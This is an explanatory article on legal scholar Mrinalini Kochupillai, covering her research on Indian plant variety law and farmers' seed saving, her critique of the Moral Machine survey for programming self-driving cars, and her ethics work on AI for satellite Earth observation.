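# Mrinalini Kochupillai: her career and her work on seed law and AI ethics

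## Legal training and the study of Indian seed law, 2003 to 2018

Mrinalini (Nalini) Kochupillai is an Indian legal scholar and professor of sustainability and business law at Hanken School of Economics in Finland. She works on seed law and the ethics of new technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence that analyses satellite images.

Kochupillai earned her first law degree at the National Law Institute University in Bhopal in 2003. She also worked as a consultant to India's National Human Rights Commission in 2001, 2002 and 2003. The Technical University of Munich, which later employed her, says her work on health and human rights contributed to legislative debates in India. In 2006 she earned a master's degree (LL.M.) in intellectual property, commerce and technology at what is now the University of New Hampshire School of Law.

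Kochupillai wrote for SpicyIP, an Indian blog on intellectual property, for about eighteen months in 2007 and 2008. One early post dealt with the Thai government's compulsory licences for medicines including the AIDS drug efavirenz. Such licences allow a manufacturer to copy a patented drug without the owner's consent. In 2008 she wrote about a bill nicknamed the "Indian Bayh-Dole", after the 1980 American law that lets universities own patents on publicly funded research. India had only around 10,000 patents in force in 2003, and she asked whether the country should first create conditions in which institutions want to protect their inventions. Her book on seeds starts from a similar doubt about whether a legal model built elsewhere works in India.

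Kochupillai was based in Munich from 2008, first on a one-year research scholarship at the Munich Intellectual Property Law Center and then, from 2009 to 2013, on a doctoral fellowship of the International Max Planck Research School for Competition and Innovation. She completed her doctorate during the fellowship, according to *Dr. Mrinalini Kochupillai*, a biography from her Max Planck years on the World Forum for Ethics in Business website. Her thesis was published as a book in 2016. According to the CV in the Technical University of Munich's *Guest Prof. Dr. Mrinalini Kochupillai*, she was a senior research fellow at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition from 2014 to 2018 and directed the Law Center's LL.M. programme from 2014 to 2017.

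### Plant variety protection and the right to save seed

In most crops, a farmer who buys seed can save part of the harvest and sow it instead of buying from the breeder again. Plant variety protection addresses this by giving the breeder of a new, distinct, uniform and stable variety an exclusive right, separate from a patent. A variety is distinct if at least one characteristic sets it apart from known varieties, uniform if its plants closely resemble one another, and stable if it stays true to its description after repeated propagation.

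The international model is UPOV, a convention adopted in Paris in 1961 and revised in 1972, 1978 and 1991. Under the 1978 version, the breeder controls the production of seed for sale, so a farmer may keep seed for the next sowing. The 1991 version extends the breeder's control to multiplication in general and lets each country decide whether to exempt farmers. Canada's exemption became narrower when the *Regulations Amending the Plant Breeders' Rights Regulations* (Canada Gazette, 2026) withdrew it from fruit, vegetables, ornamental plants, hybrids and anything growers reproduce vegetatively, for instance from cuttings or tubers.

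Farmers who breed plants have difficulty meeting the uniformity condition. Their landraces, locally adapted populations that they have kept and selected over generations, vary from plant to plant and change over time. *Cast into the Stones of International Law* (2022), a chapter that takes up Kochupillai's ideas, explains that the variation that helps a landrace survive drought or pests also keeps it from meeting UPOV's standards.

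India came late to plant variety protection, and under pressure from the World Trade Organisation's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, which obliges members to protect plant varieties through patents, a special law of their own, or both. Lushington explains in *The Registration of Plant Varieties by Farmers in India* that agriculture had until then been wholly outside Indian intellectual property law. The Indian Parliament's *Protection of Plant Varieties and Farmers' Rights Act, 2001*, here the Indian Plant Variety Act, moved away from treating plant wealth as common heritage. Its preamble states two aims, to recognise farmers for conserving and improving plant genetic resources and to stimulate public and private investment in new varieties. The Act's definition of a breeder includes a farmer or a group of farmers.

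The Act came into force in two stages, in 2005 and 2006, and the registry began accepting applications in 2007. A registered breeder holds the exclusive right for 15 years in annual crops and 18 years in trees and vines. Farmers have nine rights, in the count that Lushington follows. They may register their own varieties free of charge and claim a share of the benefits when a company breeds from them. They may also save, sow, exchange, share and sell seed, even of a protected variety, provided they do not sell it as branded seed. This right goes well beyond anything in UPOV.

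It is of little use, however, for first-generation (F1) hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing two inbred parent lines. Each parent carries two identical copies of nearly every gene, so every hybrid plant receives the same mixture, and the crop is uniform and usually high-yielding. Where the parents had different versions of a gene, A and a, every hybrid is Aa, but in the next generation a quarter are AA, half are Aa and a quarter are aa. The chance that an offspring keeps the hybrid's combination at *n* independent genes is (1/2)^*n*, which is less than one in a thousand for ten genes. Saved hybrid seed therefore produces an uneven field and a poorer harvest, so farmers buy fresh seed each year.

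Most pulses (lentils, chickpeas and other edible legumes) fertilise themselves, so saved seed comes up much like its parent, and crossing them on a commercial scale is laborious. Farmers who grow hybrid crops have a biological reason to buy new seed every season, but only the law could make pulse farmers do so, and the Indian Plant Variety Act expressly lets farmers save seed.

### Sustainable innovation, from Shiva to Schumpeter

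Kochupillai (2016), in *Promoting Sustainable Innovations in Plant Varieties*, asked whether this system encourages the right sort of innovation. The book is her Munich thesis, seven chapters and 335 pages, and the concept in its title is her own. In a later summary of it, Kochupillai (2018) defines sustainable innovations in plant varieties as innovations that by their very nature

- (i) permit agrobiodiversity, the variety of crops and the genetic variation within them, to survive, improve and evolve on farms;
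- (ii) maintain the rich genetic variability in that agrobiodiversity across different regions and climates;
- (iii) exclude no potential innovator from the process of innovation; and
- (iv) thereby ensure that both formal innovation (by professional breeders) and informal innovation (by farmers) can continue in the generations to come.

The "thereby" makes the fourth part a consequence of the other three more than a further condition. The abstract of *Promoting sustainable innovations in plant varieties* (2016) reduces the four parts to three by merging the first two, and it leaves out improvement and evolution. The longer version is the better guide to her thinking, because in her view a farmer who keeps a landrace going from season to season is also improving it. That makes in situ conservation (keeping varieties alive by growing them rather than storing them in seed banks) a form of innovation.

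The philosophical argument begins with Shiva, the Hindu god of destruction and renewal, whom Kochupillai takes as a symbol of sustainable innovation. She contrasts him with "creative destruction", Joseph Schumpeter's phrase for the way new products and firms replace old ones under capitalism, and with the related ideas of the German economist Werner Sombart. T. P. Rajendran and Amit Kumar describe the contrast in their 2017 review of the book for *Asian Biotechnology and Development Review*, the journal of the New Delhi think tank RIS. In Schumpeter's process, nobody forces the old product out. It may return in an improved version or as an antique, or it may disappear completely.

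For most goods this does little harm. Engineers don't need a working typewriter factory to design a laptop, for example. But plant breeders make new varieties from the genes of old ones, and a landrace stops adapting when farmers stop growing it, even if a seed bank keeps a frozen sample. Creative destruction in seeds can therefore remove the genetic material that breeders need for later varieties.

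It is a good argument for treating seeds as a special case, but the resulting definition is strict. An F1 hybrid fails the first condition and probably the third because farmers cannot usefully reproduce it, regardless of its effect on their income. The conclusion that a regime built around hybrids and exclusive rights does not promote sustainable innovation therefore follows largely from the definition. Kochupillai still needed data to establish how farmers and companies behave under the Act.

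### The farmer survey and the protection filings

She used mixed methods. Her qualitative research consisted of historical research, legal analysis and interviews with stakeholders, and her quantitative research used two sets of numerical data. She combined the qualitative and quantitative results only when interpreting them.

The first set of data came from a survey. Kochupillai reports that the research involved more than 200 farmers, agricultural extension officers (who advise farmers on new techniques) and academic researchers in two regions of India. She divided the population into groups, sampled at random within each, gave the farmers a structured questionnaire and analysed their answers econometrically. Springer's description of her book gives a smaller figure, more than 150 farmers in one important hotspot of agrobiodiversity. The two figures are compatible if the larger one also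 counts the officers, the researchers and people in the second region. The second set of data came from the applications for plant variety protection that breeders filed in India from 2007 to 2013.

Her survey contradicted an assumption behind the farmer's right to save seed in both the Indian Act and UPOV 1978. Lawmakers had assumed that farmers save seed to avoid the cost of buying it, and that they do so to much the same extent whatever their region, crop, schooling or size of holding. She found that farmers who could choose between saving their own seed and buying an improved variety bought the improved variety, and stopped conserving and improving their own. Farmers conserved seed only in crops for which the market offered no improved variety. The Indian government also actively encourages seed replacement, the sowing of newly bought seed in place of saved seed.

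The filings were relevant to a different hope, that legal protection would draw breeders to crops that lack biological protection. This had not happened by 2013. Private companies were working mainly on crops suited to hybrids, such as cotton, maize and pearl millet. They did almost no research on self-pollinating crops, especially pulses, just as before the Act.

From these results Kochupillai draws her strongest claim, that intellectual property rights and the policies around them act as "perverse incentives". Farmers maintain agrobiodiversity by saving and exchanging seed, which is a precondition of their innovation and, in her view, almost a synonym for it. Breeders' rights and the seed replacement policy both favour seed from the formal sector, and farmers who switch to that seed stop saving their own. Measures meant to encourage innovation therefore weaken one of its sources, and farmers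 who used to innovate become, as she puts it, labourers. Society gets little in return, because inventors already profit from hybrid technology and need no additional legal right. A right to save seed also does little to help if the same government is urging farmers to buy it.

She goes further and connects buying seed, pesticide, fertiliser and water with debt and, in some regions, with farmers' suicides. A survey of seed choices cannot establish that connection, so it is best read as context. Her recommendation is more cautious. According to the RIS reviewers, she concludes that promoting sustainable innovation will probably require legal regimes other than intellectual property.

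### How far the evidence reaches

Two regions are a small base for a country with more than a hundred million farm holdings. A well-studied exception is still enough to refute the assumption Kochupillai attacked, that seed saving is equally common everywhere. Her finding that farmers prefer improved seed when they can get it needs more support, and it might well fail in dry or hilly districts. *Cast into the Stones of International Law* itself notes that uniform seed performs as promised only with careful irrigation, fertiliser and pest control, which subsistence farms on marginal land often lack. The choice of a hotspot strengthens her case somewhat, since farmers there would be expected to hold on to old varieties longest.

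The filing data are harder to use. There were no applications before 2007, so any comparison with earlier private research needs evidence from other sources. Breeding a variety can take a decade, so many applications up to 2013 must come from crosses made before the registry opened. Applications also show what companies thought worth protecting, which is not quite the same as what they were working on. The data do support the conclusion that the hoped-for move into pulses had not happened after seven years. They don't show whether it would have come later, or whether thin margins would have kept companies out under any law.

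The two findings are also hard to reconcile. If companies would have bred hybrids anyway, and the Act did not change what they bred, then the Act can hardly explain why so much improved seed reached farmers and tempted them away from saving their own. Seed replacement and the hybrids themselves look like stronger causes, and hybrid breeding in India is decades older than the Act. Kochupillai's wording allows for this, because she blames intellectual property rights together with "associated policies". But the evidence better fits a narrower thesis, that the Act did not protect conservation on farms while other policies weakened it.

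The Act could by itself do harm through registration. It exempts farmers' varieties from the test of novelty but, according to Lushington, not from the test of distinctness, uniformity and stability. A farmer who wants a certificate may therefore have a reason to reduce the variation in a landrace until it passes. This is plausible, but a survey about buying and saving seed does not test it.

Rajendran, a former senior official of India's agricultural research council, and Kumar liked the book and thought its field research supported the analysis. They also gave the plant breeder's view, noting that Kochupillai concentrates on the seed industry, whereas public institutions bred the major varieties that Indian farmers grew until the end of the twentieth century. Private companies' neglect of pulses therefore does not show that public breeders neglected them too.

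The RIS reviewers also defend seed replacement. They argue that farmers' own seed degenerates after a few seasons if neighbouring plots carry other varieties of the same crop, and that fresh seed restores its purity. This argument is most persuasive for crops that cross freely with their neighbours and least persuasive for self-pollinating pulses. The reviewers and Kochupillai also disagree about values, which more data would not resolve, since she sees the mixing that a seed technologist calls degeneration as part of how agrobiodiversity evolves.

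Graham Dutfield of the University of Leeds also reviewed the book, in a piece Kochupillai called "very creative, engaging and unusual". She partnered with Leeds on a British-funded project that built on the findings with Indian farmers.

Independent figures on farmers' registrations partly support her view. Lushington reviewed all farmers' applications up to 2011–12 and saw no sign that the Act had spurred innovation. No farmer had yet earned any tangible income from a registered variety. Officials at the Protection of Plant Varieties and Farmers' Rights Authority, which administers the Act, conceded that few farmers even knew of the right. Earning income from a certificate requires capital to multiply, label and market the seed.

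The Authority has granted many more certificates since, reaching a total of 10,018 by 31 October 2025, according to Rural Voice's *Amending India's Plant Varieties and Farmers' Rights Act*. Of these, 5,038 were for farmers' varieties, a share that suggests, at first sight, that the law does not shut farmers out. The article's author, the policy analyst Shalini, objects that all of these farmers' varieties are "extant" (existing) and none is "new". Her objection is less telling than it sounds, because the Indian Parliament's definition of an extant variety includes every farmers' variety. The count therefore doesn't show whether farmers are still innovating, though it does show that they, or organisations filing for them, have registered thousands of older varieties. Shalini also reports that certificate holders still get little institutional help in bringing their seed to market, much as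 Lushington found in 2012.

A dispute over potatoes shows how the Act works for a crop without the biological protection that hybrids give breeders. Farmers can replant tubers, so a company that wants control has to go to court. In 2018 and 2019 PepsiCo India sued at least nine farmers in Gujarat over FL 2027, the potato variety used in Lay's chips, and asked for more than 10 million rupees from each before it withdrew the cases. The activist Kavitha Kuruganti then applied to have the registration cancelled, and the Authority revoked it in 2021. *SC upholds PepsiCo's potato variety registration* (Shagun, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court let the registration stand in August 2026. The court held that suing farmers is no ground for revocation, but that a farmer whom PepsiCo sues may still rely on the statutory right to save and sell. Kuruganti objected that farmers now have to prove that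 right in court. The case suggests a limit to Kochupillai's argument, because although biology may make legal protection unnecessary for hybrids, PepsiCo evidently thought it worth having for potatoes.

Parliament has amended the Act once, in 2021, and may amend it again. A twelve-member committee led by R. S. Paroda, a former head of the agricultural research council, heard from industry, public breeders and farmers until the end of October 2025. It is to send the agriculture ministry its proposed amendments. Rural Voice reports that the seed industry wants one national licence to replace separate requirements under three laws.

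A separate draft, the Seeds Bill 2025, deals with the quality of seed on sale. It exempts farmers and reaffirms their right to save, exchange and sell seed, according to Agri Times' *Seeds Bill 2025 backs farmers rights, tightens seed quality norms*. In August 2026, farmers' groups nevertheless warned members of parliament that the bill, together with trade talks with the European Union and the United States, could push India towards UPOV-style limits on saving seed (Chauhan 2026, *Farmer groups warn MPs that Seeds Bill and trade deals could weaken …*). The government was still consulting farmers in September (Choubey 2026, *Centre to hold nationwide farmer consultation on new Seed Act*). Much of this dispute is about whether farmers may save seed, but the responses Kochupillai collected suggest that whether they do so depends more on what seed shops stock.

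## Self-driving cars and the case against programming by opinion survey, 2018 to 2020

In 2018 Kochupillai moved from the Max Planck Institute to the Chair of Business Ethics at the Technical University of Munich, where she worked until 2019. Christoph Lütge, who holds the chair, had sat on the commission that wrote Germany's ethics code for self-driving cars. In 2020 Kochupillai, Lütge and the researcher Franziska Poszler published *Programming Away Human Rights and Responsibilities?*, which criticises the best-known survey of what the public wants self-driving cars to do when a fatal crash is unavoidable. The paper argues that turning the survey's results into software would violate human rights.

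### The Moral Machine and its purpose

The survey was an online game called the Moral Machine, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities launched in June 2016. In each scenario, a self-driving car is about to crash, and the player decides whether it stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. A session had 13 scenarios, with one to five characters in each group. The characters included children, old people, executives, homeless people, dogs and cats. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018).

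They estimated how much each attribute changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over all the other attributes. For age the result was

P(spared | young) − P(spared | old) = 0.49.

Each choice spared exactly one of two groups. When the groups differed in age, players saved the younger one about three times in four. They also strongly preferred to save people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. The researchers sorted 130 countries into a Western, an Eastern and a Southern cluster. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which is mainly Latin American.

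Awad and colleagues hoped to contribute to "global, socially acceptable principles for machine ethics". (The critics' abstract misquotes the last two words as "machine learning".) They said the three strongest preferences could serve as "building blocks", and they looked forward to machines that "unerringly follow" what a community decides is right. But they wrote that public preferences need not be the "primary arbiter" of policy, and that policymakers should not take a self-selected sample as the "final word". In their view, a government may refuse to give children priority, but it should be ready to explain why and to face a backlash when a car kills a child.

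Kochupillai, Lütge and Poszler treat the survey paper as a recommendation to program cars by majority preference, but the paper does not go that far. Their objections are stronger against a policy that someone else might base on the data.

### Choices made in an armchair

Kochupillai and her co-authors object that the players' position was nothing like a driver's. Players knew for certain who would die under each option and had unlimited time to decide. The characters had no names and no connection to the player, whereas on a real road the teenager might be the driver's daughter. The co-authors cite evidence that drivers save the greater number when they can deliberate but fail to do so under time pressure. They also cite earlier work by three of the Moral Machine's authors, who found that people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers but don't want to buy one.

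There is some evidence against this objection. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, gave traffic dilemmas to 178 people with an average age in the low twenties. Some dilemmas were plain text and others were drives in virtual reality, with as little as 1.2 seconds to respond. The format made little difference to people's choices. They saved children about 90% of the time and the elderly about 10%, although in one of the two experiments realistic scenes made them value the elderly more. Virtual reality cannot reproduce the fear of a real crash, but considering a dilemma in the abstract seems to affect people's choices less than the critics suppose.

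The Moral Machine's designers also have a more basic reply, which is that engineers can program a car in advance, so it makes sense to ask what people think best when they have time to reflect. The designers never wanted cars to copy a frightened driver's reflexes.

The game's more damaging flaw is that players had to pick a victim. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, describes a smaller experiment in which Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both sides equally. The share of people who wanted to save those of higher social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted the car to ignore age. The effect on the preference for saving more lives is less clear, because Hölzer and a recent book that relies on the study read the supplementary data in opposite ways. Kochupillai, Lütge and Poszler complain that the game fixed the available actions, but they use the point to defend free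 will rather than to question the numbers.

### An equal right to life

The legal objection would stand even if the survey were perfect. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Everyone has a right to life, which a state may not suspend even in an emergency. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits killing only in a few situations, such as defence against violence, a lawful arrest or the suppression of a riot.
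2. The Convention and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights guarantee this right without discrimination.
3. A car that always hits the old, or always hits the young, gives one category of people less protection than another.
4. The law therefore cannot permit such a program, even if most citizens approve of it.

The argument is persuasive for gender or social status. For age, it has to rely on "other status", since neither document lists age among the forbidden grounds. It is much weaker against a program that simply saves the larger group, because Article 2 also obliges states to take precautions against deadly risks, and a government could say it was doing that. Kochupillai appealed to human rights again in her later guidance for scientists.

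Kochupillai, Lütge and Poszler add that in an unprogrammed crash each person has a 50% chance of survival, which a program would reduce to zero for one group. This premise is doubtful because human drivers do not choose at random, as the split between children and the elderly in the virtual-reality experiment suggests. Software without a rule for dilemmas can still brake in its lane, for example, and hit whoever is there. Sensors are also biased because, as Hölzer points out, children are smaller and harder to detect. Only a random choice would give each side an even chance, and the three writers say in a note that they are not arguing for one. The legal argument does not depend on the 50% figure, however. A rule against old people is wrong because it selects them for being old, whatever their chances would otherwise have been.

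### Rule 9 and the trading of victims

Kochupillai and her co-authors support their argument with the German code, which Lütge had helped to write. The code, published by the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), is a set of 20 guidelines, not a statute. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. Awad and colleagues had acknowledged that the ban on age distinctions conflicts with their respondents' wishes.

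The Commission defends the rule by judging a program before anyone knows who would be hit. Otherwise the rule seems to contradict itself, because a car that swerves towards one person to reduce the number of injured trades her for the others. Suppose a car is heading for five people and could swerve towards one. Someone who knows only that she will be among the six has a 5/6 chance of death if the car is programmed to stay on course, and a 1/6 chance if it is programmed to swerve, so everyone has reason beforehand to want the program that swerves. The Commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which lowers everybody's risk although it will harm a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. It requires the program to reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". A rule that spares the young fails this condition because it protects children by putting old people in greater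 danger.

This is only a partial explanation, because once the car reaches the crossing, the one person is identifiable, and the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving says that nobody may sacrifice her to save several others. The commission then suggests that the answer may differ if several lives are already under immediate threat, but acknowledges that its members did not fully agree. The condition of equal risk may also not hold in practice, since a cyclist who rides alone will be in the smaller group more often than a bus passenger. Kochupillai, Lütge and Poszler quote the whole rule without discussing this difficulty.

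### Who is liable when the car kills a child

To show how a court might treat programming based on the survey, they imagine a manufacturer, M, that programs its cars to spare the elderly in country B because the public there prefers it. A person, P, buys one. The car faces a dilemma, follows its program and kills a child, whose parents sue both P and M for negligence. The parents must prove that the defendant owed the child a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was the direct or foreseeable cause of the death.

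P is probably not liable, according to the authors. All cars on sale in B have the same program, and P could only watch once the dilemma arose. Buying the car was not the proximate cause of the death.

M is in a worse position. It owes a duty to anyone it should foresee its product harming, including a child on the road. The program caused the death, which was foreseeable and, once the dilemma arose, inevitable. The remaining question is breach, or whether M acted as a reasonable person would. M would presumably cite the survey to argue that most people in B thought the program reasonable.

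Kochupillai and her co-authors respond by citing the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Healthcare at Home Limited v The Common Services Agency* (2014). English and Scottish lawyers traditionally picture the reasonable person as a passenger on the Clapham omnibus. Lord Reed explained that a party cannot call actual passengers as witnesses to prove what this person would do, because the reasonable person is a legal standard that the court itself applies. By the same reasoning, a poll of millions could not prove it either. The co-authors therefore expect a court to hold M liable, perhaps even without proof of fault, because the car was inherently dangerous to children. A human driver who made the same choice in a split second would probably escape liability unless he had been reckless.

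The ruling supports the paper's argument less than the paper suggests. The case concerned a tender for medical services in Scotland, and the UK Supreme Court accepted that evidence of circumstances may inform the standard. Under the ruling, M cannot use a survey to prove that its program is reasonable, but this does not establish that the program is unreasonable. That claim has to rest on the equal right to life. The ruling also does not prevent a parliament from consulting surveys before it legislates.

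P's position also depends on the country. In Germany the keeper of a vehicle is liable for deaths it causes without proof of fault, so P or P's insurer would probably have to pay. As for M, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving compares crash software with an airbag. When an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to reduce such risks. That reasoning would protect a maker whose software lowered the danger to everyone, but it would hardly help M, whose program picked out children.

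The example also has a factual problem. The Moral Machine's Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing the young, not a preference for sparing the old, so the data would not lead M to this program. The legal reasoning would be the same if the victim were a pensioner.

### Drivers and makers without responsibility

The ethical objection is partly that players never learned whether the driver had been speeding or looking away, which most people would want to know before deciding who should bear the harm. But the authors worry more that if machines decide matters of life and death even when a human could, people will get used to accepting the outcome as fate. Some buyers may prefer full automation because it frees them of blame.

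Under ordinary negligence law, the manufacturer, M, would be liable, which gives it a reason to build safer cars. If a statute prescribed the survey's preferences, M could say that it had obeyed the law, and Kochupillai, Lütge and Poszler also fear that the parents would then have no remedy against anyone. But a legislature can prescribe software and still guarantee compensation, for example through keeper liability, which Germany has.

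The prediction about drivers is harder to assess. The paper cites research in which people hesitated to give machines tasks that affect others, so the fatalism it warns about was not yet typical. It argues for leaving the choice to the individual, because one driver may justifiably spare the young and another the old. This makes sense while somebody is driving, but a car with no driver needs instructions from someone. Letting each owner choose them would let the people inside the car decide how much danger to impose on those outside.

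The paper makes a good point about people outside the car. Awad and colleagues described their sample as close to the internet-connected, technically minded people likely to buy self-driving cars early. If cars followed the survey results, poorer pedestrians would be subject to the preferences of people who can afford to ride in them.

### What surveys are for, and what German law now requires

The Moral Machine's designers agree that experts should settle these questions, not referendums. But they think experts still need to know public opinion, either to break a tie or to prepare for anger at an unpopular rule. They also argue that rare dilemmas represent a common problem, which is how a car distributes small risks whenever it chooses how much room to leave a cyclist. Suppose ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and program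 B would kill 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs save 80 lives, so the number of deaths is no basis for choosing between them.

The German condition of equal risk reduction is nearly enough to decide between the two programs. Program A cuts deaths by 81% for passengers and 75% for cyclists, while B cuts them by 99% and 5%. A principle can therefore settle some of the questions that the designers wanted to settle by survey, although people would still have to agree on the principle.

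Kochupillai and her co-authors would rather use surveys to ask people which data they are willing to share so that cars and roads can exchange warnings of danger. The law allows limits on privacy that it does not allow on the right to life, and better warnings would prevent many dilemmas.

Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving adopted part of the Commission's code. A self-driving car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm and to put human life above other interests. If harm to people is unavoidable, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics, so M's program would be illegal. A 2022 decree adds that the car may not rank its occupants' lives above those of people outside, and European Union rules from the same year contain both prohibitions.

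Yet the Act omits Rule 9's ban on offsetting victims, and it does not say whether a car should swerve to save the larger group. R157, a United Nations regulation for less automated cars, allows a car to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking and causes no collision with anyone else. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, argues that braking should be the default in every crash scenario, because a car cannot yet predict well enough whom it would hit by swerving.

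## Ethics of AI for satellite observation and geoscience, 2020 to 2025

In June 2020, Kochupillai became a guest professor at the Technical University of Munich and head of the ethics group at the AI4EO lab. AI4EO stands for "AI for Earth observation", the use of AI to analyse data about the Earth's surface, mostly from satellites. The university runs the lab with the German Aerospace Center, under the remote sensing scientist Xiaoxiang Zhu. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Earth Observation* (2024), a page by the university's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI), the lab brought together 27 scientists and 20 organisations across nine countries. They worked on how AI reasons about satellite data, how uncertain its results are, and what ethical questions it raises.

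Scientists have analysed satellite data with machine learning for decades. Kochupillai's four-page conference paper, *Outline of a Novel Approach for Identifying Ethical Issues* (2021), attributes the growing ethical concern to sharper images and to the practice of combining satellite data with other sources. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels at best ten metres wide, so a small house fills about one. The sharpest commercial images have pixels about 30 centimetres wide, so the same house covers more than a thousand, and software can pick out cars and roofing materials. If researchers add social media posts, they can also start to guess who lives there and how they live, usually without the residents' knowledge.

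Kochupillai began by interviewing the lab's researchers about their work. In October 2022 she told Germany's research ministry (BMBF), in *Ancient wisdom, new knowledge*, that she found genuine interest in ethics, but that most colleagues, including some very experienced ones, had no idea how or even why they should consider it. Some feared that a journal would reject a paper that discussed ethics.

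### Six duties and a better research question

*Earth Observation and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Kochupillai, Kahl, Michael Schmitt, Hannes Taubenböck and Zhu, is a tutorial for scientists who use AI in Earth observation. It explains the main ethical issues with examples from the field and provides a flowchart that scientists can use to look for such issues in research they have already begun.

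The five authors drew on an earlier survey of national AI guidelines, which had found eleven recurring principles, and on four other sources. They merged these into six categories of duty. *Artificial intelligence to advance Earth observation* (Tuia, Schindler and colleagues, 2023), a review of the whole field by 14 authors including Kochupillai, reproduces the categories.

| Duty | What it asks of a scientist who works with satellite data |
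|---|---|
| Privacy | Avoid stigmatising people, respect the autonomy of communities and the sovereignty of states, and settle who owns the data |
| Honesty | Disclose how representative the data are, make the model explainable, and keep training data separate from test data |
| Integrity | Build a robust model, report its uncertainty and limits, and guard against attacks and threats to national security |
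| Fairness | Use diverse data, choose labels with cultural sensitivity, and let standards emerge democratically |
| Responsibility | Keep humans in charge, learn about conditions on the ground, and answer for the results |
| Sustainability | Protect the environment and avoid "colonialist science" |

Privacy has an unusually broad meaning here. Few satellite images show a recognisable person, so the harm mostly falls on a neighbourhood, a tribe or a country. The duties can also conflict. Honesty requires scientists to be open about their data, but integrity may require them to withhold some, such as the exact location of a refugee camp. The list does not rank the duties, and Tuia and colleagues think divergent principles need balancing case by case.

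Tuia and colleagues use "colonialist science" to mean research on places that the researchers never visit but come to think they know. Specialists in remote sensing check their results against "ground truth", for example by visiting a field to confirm that a green patch is maize. Tuia and colleagues want these specialists to learn about the region's economy, culture and politics as well. They see no ethical problem when satellite data on farms are used only to inform the farmers, but they do see one when a government bases a policy on the data that harms individual farmers, who often don't know that anyone collected the data.

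Kochupillai and colleagues also recommend looking for "ethical opportunities". When every choice available to scientists in a project would hurt somebody, they propose redesigning the research question so that the work addresses the underlying problem. They illustrate this in four fields.

Slum mapping shows how this might work. Suppose a team trains a model to map slums. An accurate map may stigmatise the residents or help a city to evict them, but residents of a settlement left off the map may miss out on water pipes and drains. Tuia and colleagues therefore ask what the map is for, which is presumably to improve living conditions in crowded areas. They recommend more constructive labels and research that goes beyond labelling. *Conducting Ethically Mindful Earth Observation Research* (2023), a short paper by Kochupillai and Taubenböck, is also about how to reframe slum mapping. A team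 might ask, for instance, which streets are too narrow for an ambulance or which houses flood every year, and share the answers with the residents first.

The new question is better because it doesn't label anyone, which reduces the stigma, and it makes a helpful use, such as a repair, more likely. But the houses that flood every year are often the ones that would have been labeled a slum on the first map, and a city that wants the land could cite the flooding as its reason to clear them. Preventing such harmful uses would take further measures, such as legal protection for the residents or control over who receives the map.

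### Skanda and the intentions of the researcher

Kochupillai had meanwhile come to think that lists of duties were not enough. Western ethics mostly judges an act by the actor's duties or by its consequences, but she argued in the ministry interview that researchers working on a new technology are not fully aware of either. Her paper on self-driving cars had relied on a duty to protect all lives equally, but the harm in that case is easy to foresee because the car itself kills the victim. Harm from a satellite map is harder to foresee because it occurs only if somebody acts on the map, perhaps years later and in a country the researcher has never visited.

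Her alternative starts from Skanda, the Hindu god of war, who also appears in Tibetan Buddhism. He is a son of Shiva, whom she used as a symbol of sustainable innovation in her book on seeds. She has combined old and new in this way throughout her career. Her doctoral thesis opens with a line from the spiritual teacher Sri Sri Ravi Shankar comparing life to a tree with old roots and new branches.

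Kochupillai draws on Eastern philosophy chiefly for its interest in intentions. As Tuia and colleagues describe the method, researchers consider their own or their project's aim, whether they have thought it through ethically, and whether each step of the research corresponds to it. In April 2023, she presented a questionnaire in *An Approach Based in Eastern Philosophy to Identify Ethical Issues* that leads researchers through such a process early in a project, while they can still change the design. She also reported that her own surveys and other recent research suggest that AI ethics guidelines are of no practical use to many researchers, though her summary gives no sample size.

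The method's one clear advantage is that researchers who cannot list their duties can usually explain why they started a project. But to judge whether the label "slum" serves the aim of better housing, a team still has to predict what a city will do with the label, and Kochupillai thinks scientists cannot reliably make that kind of forecast. Good intentions are also not enough, because people who study places they have never visited often have them too. The questionnaire probably helps most by making a team write down its aim, so that others can dispute it.

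Kochupillai contributed the chapter *Earth “Observation” and the Anthropocene* (2025) to a book on dialogue between the Earth sciences and other disciplines. The chapter contrasts the "observer effect" in physics, in which measuring something alters it, with yoga philosophy, in which an observer's character, habits of thought and limited knowledge shape what they perceive. In yoga philosophy, a person can correct the resulting bias through self-awareness and practice. The chapter recommends discernment, detachment and ethical action to scientists who study the Earth from space.

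The comparison with physics is loose, because a satellite does not change a field by photographing it, but the point about perception is more useful. One of the chapter's case studies is the monitoring of small-scale mining, in which people dig for minerals with simple tools. A scientist trained to look for environmental damage sees pits and cleared forest, but the pits also provide jobs. Bolay (2023) reports that thousands of small gold mines in West Africa employ more than two million people and support at least three times as many. The chapter argues that such narrow framing neglects the balance between environmental, social and economic goals. Its other case study, weed control by satellite, leads to the same criticism.

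Bolay also wants scientists to use remote sensing reflexively and critically, with attention to its social and political effects, but reaches this view by studying mining. This supports the chapter's conclusion, though it also suggests that a scientist can reach it without yoga philosophy. The philosophy may still matter for motivation, because a researcher who practises self-examination every day may be more likely to question a project than one who fills in a form, but this would need evidence about how researchers behave.

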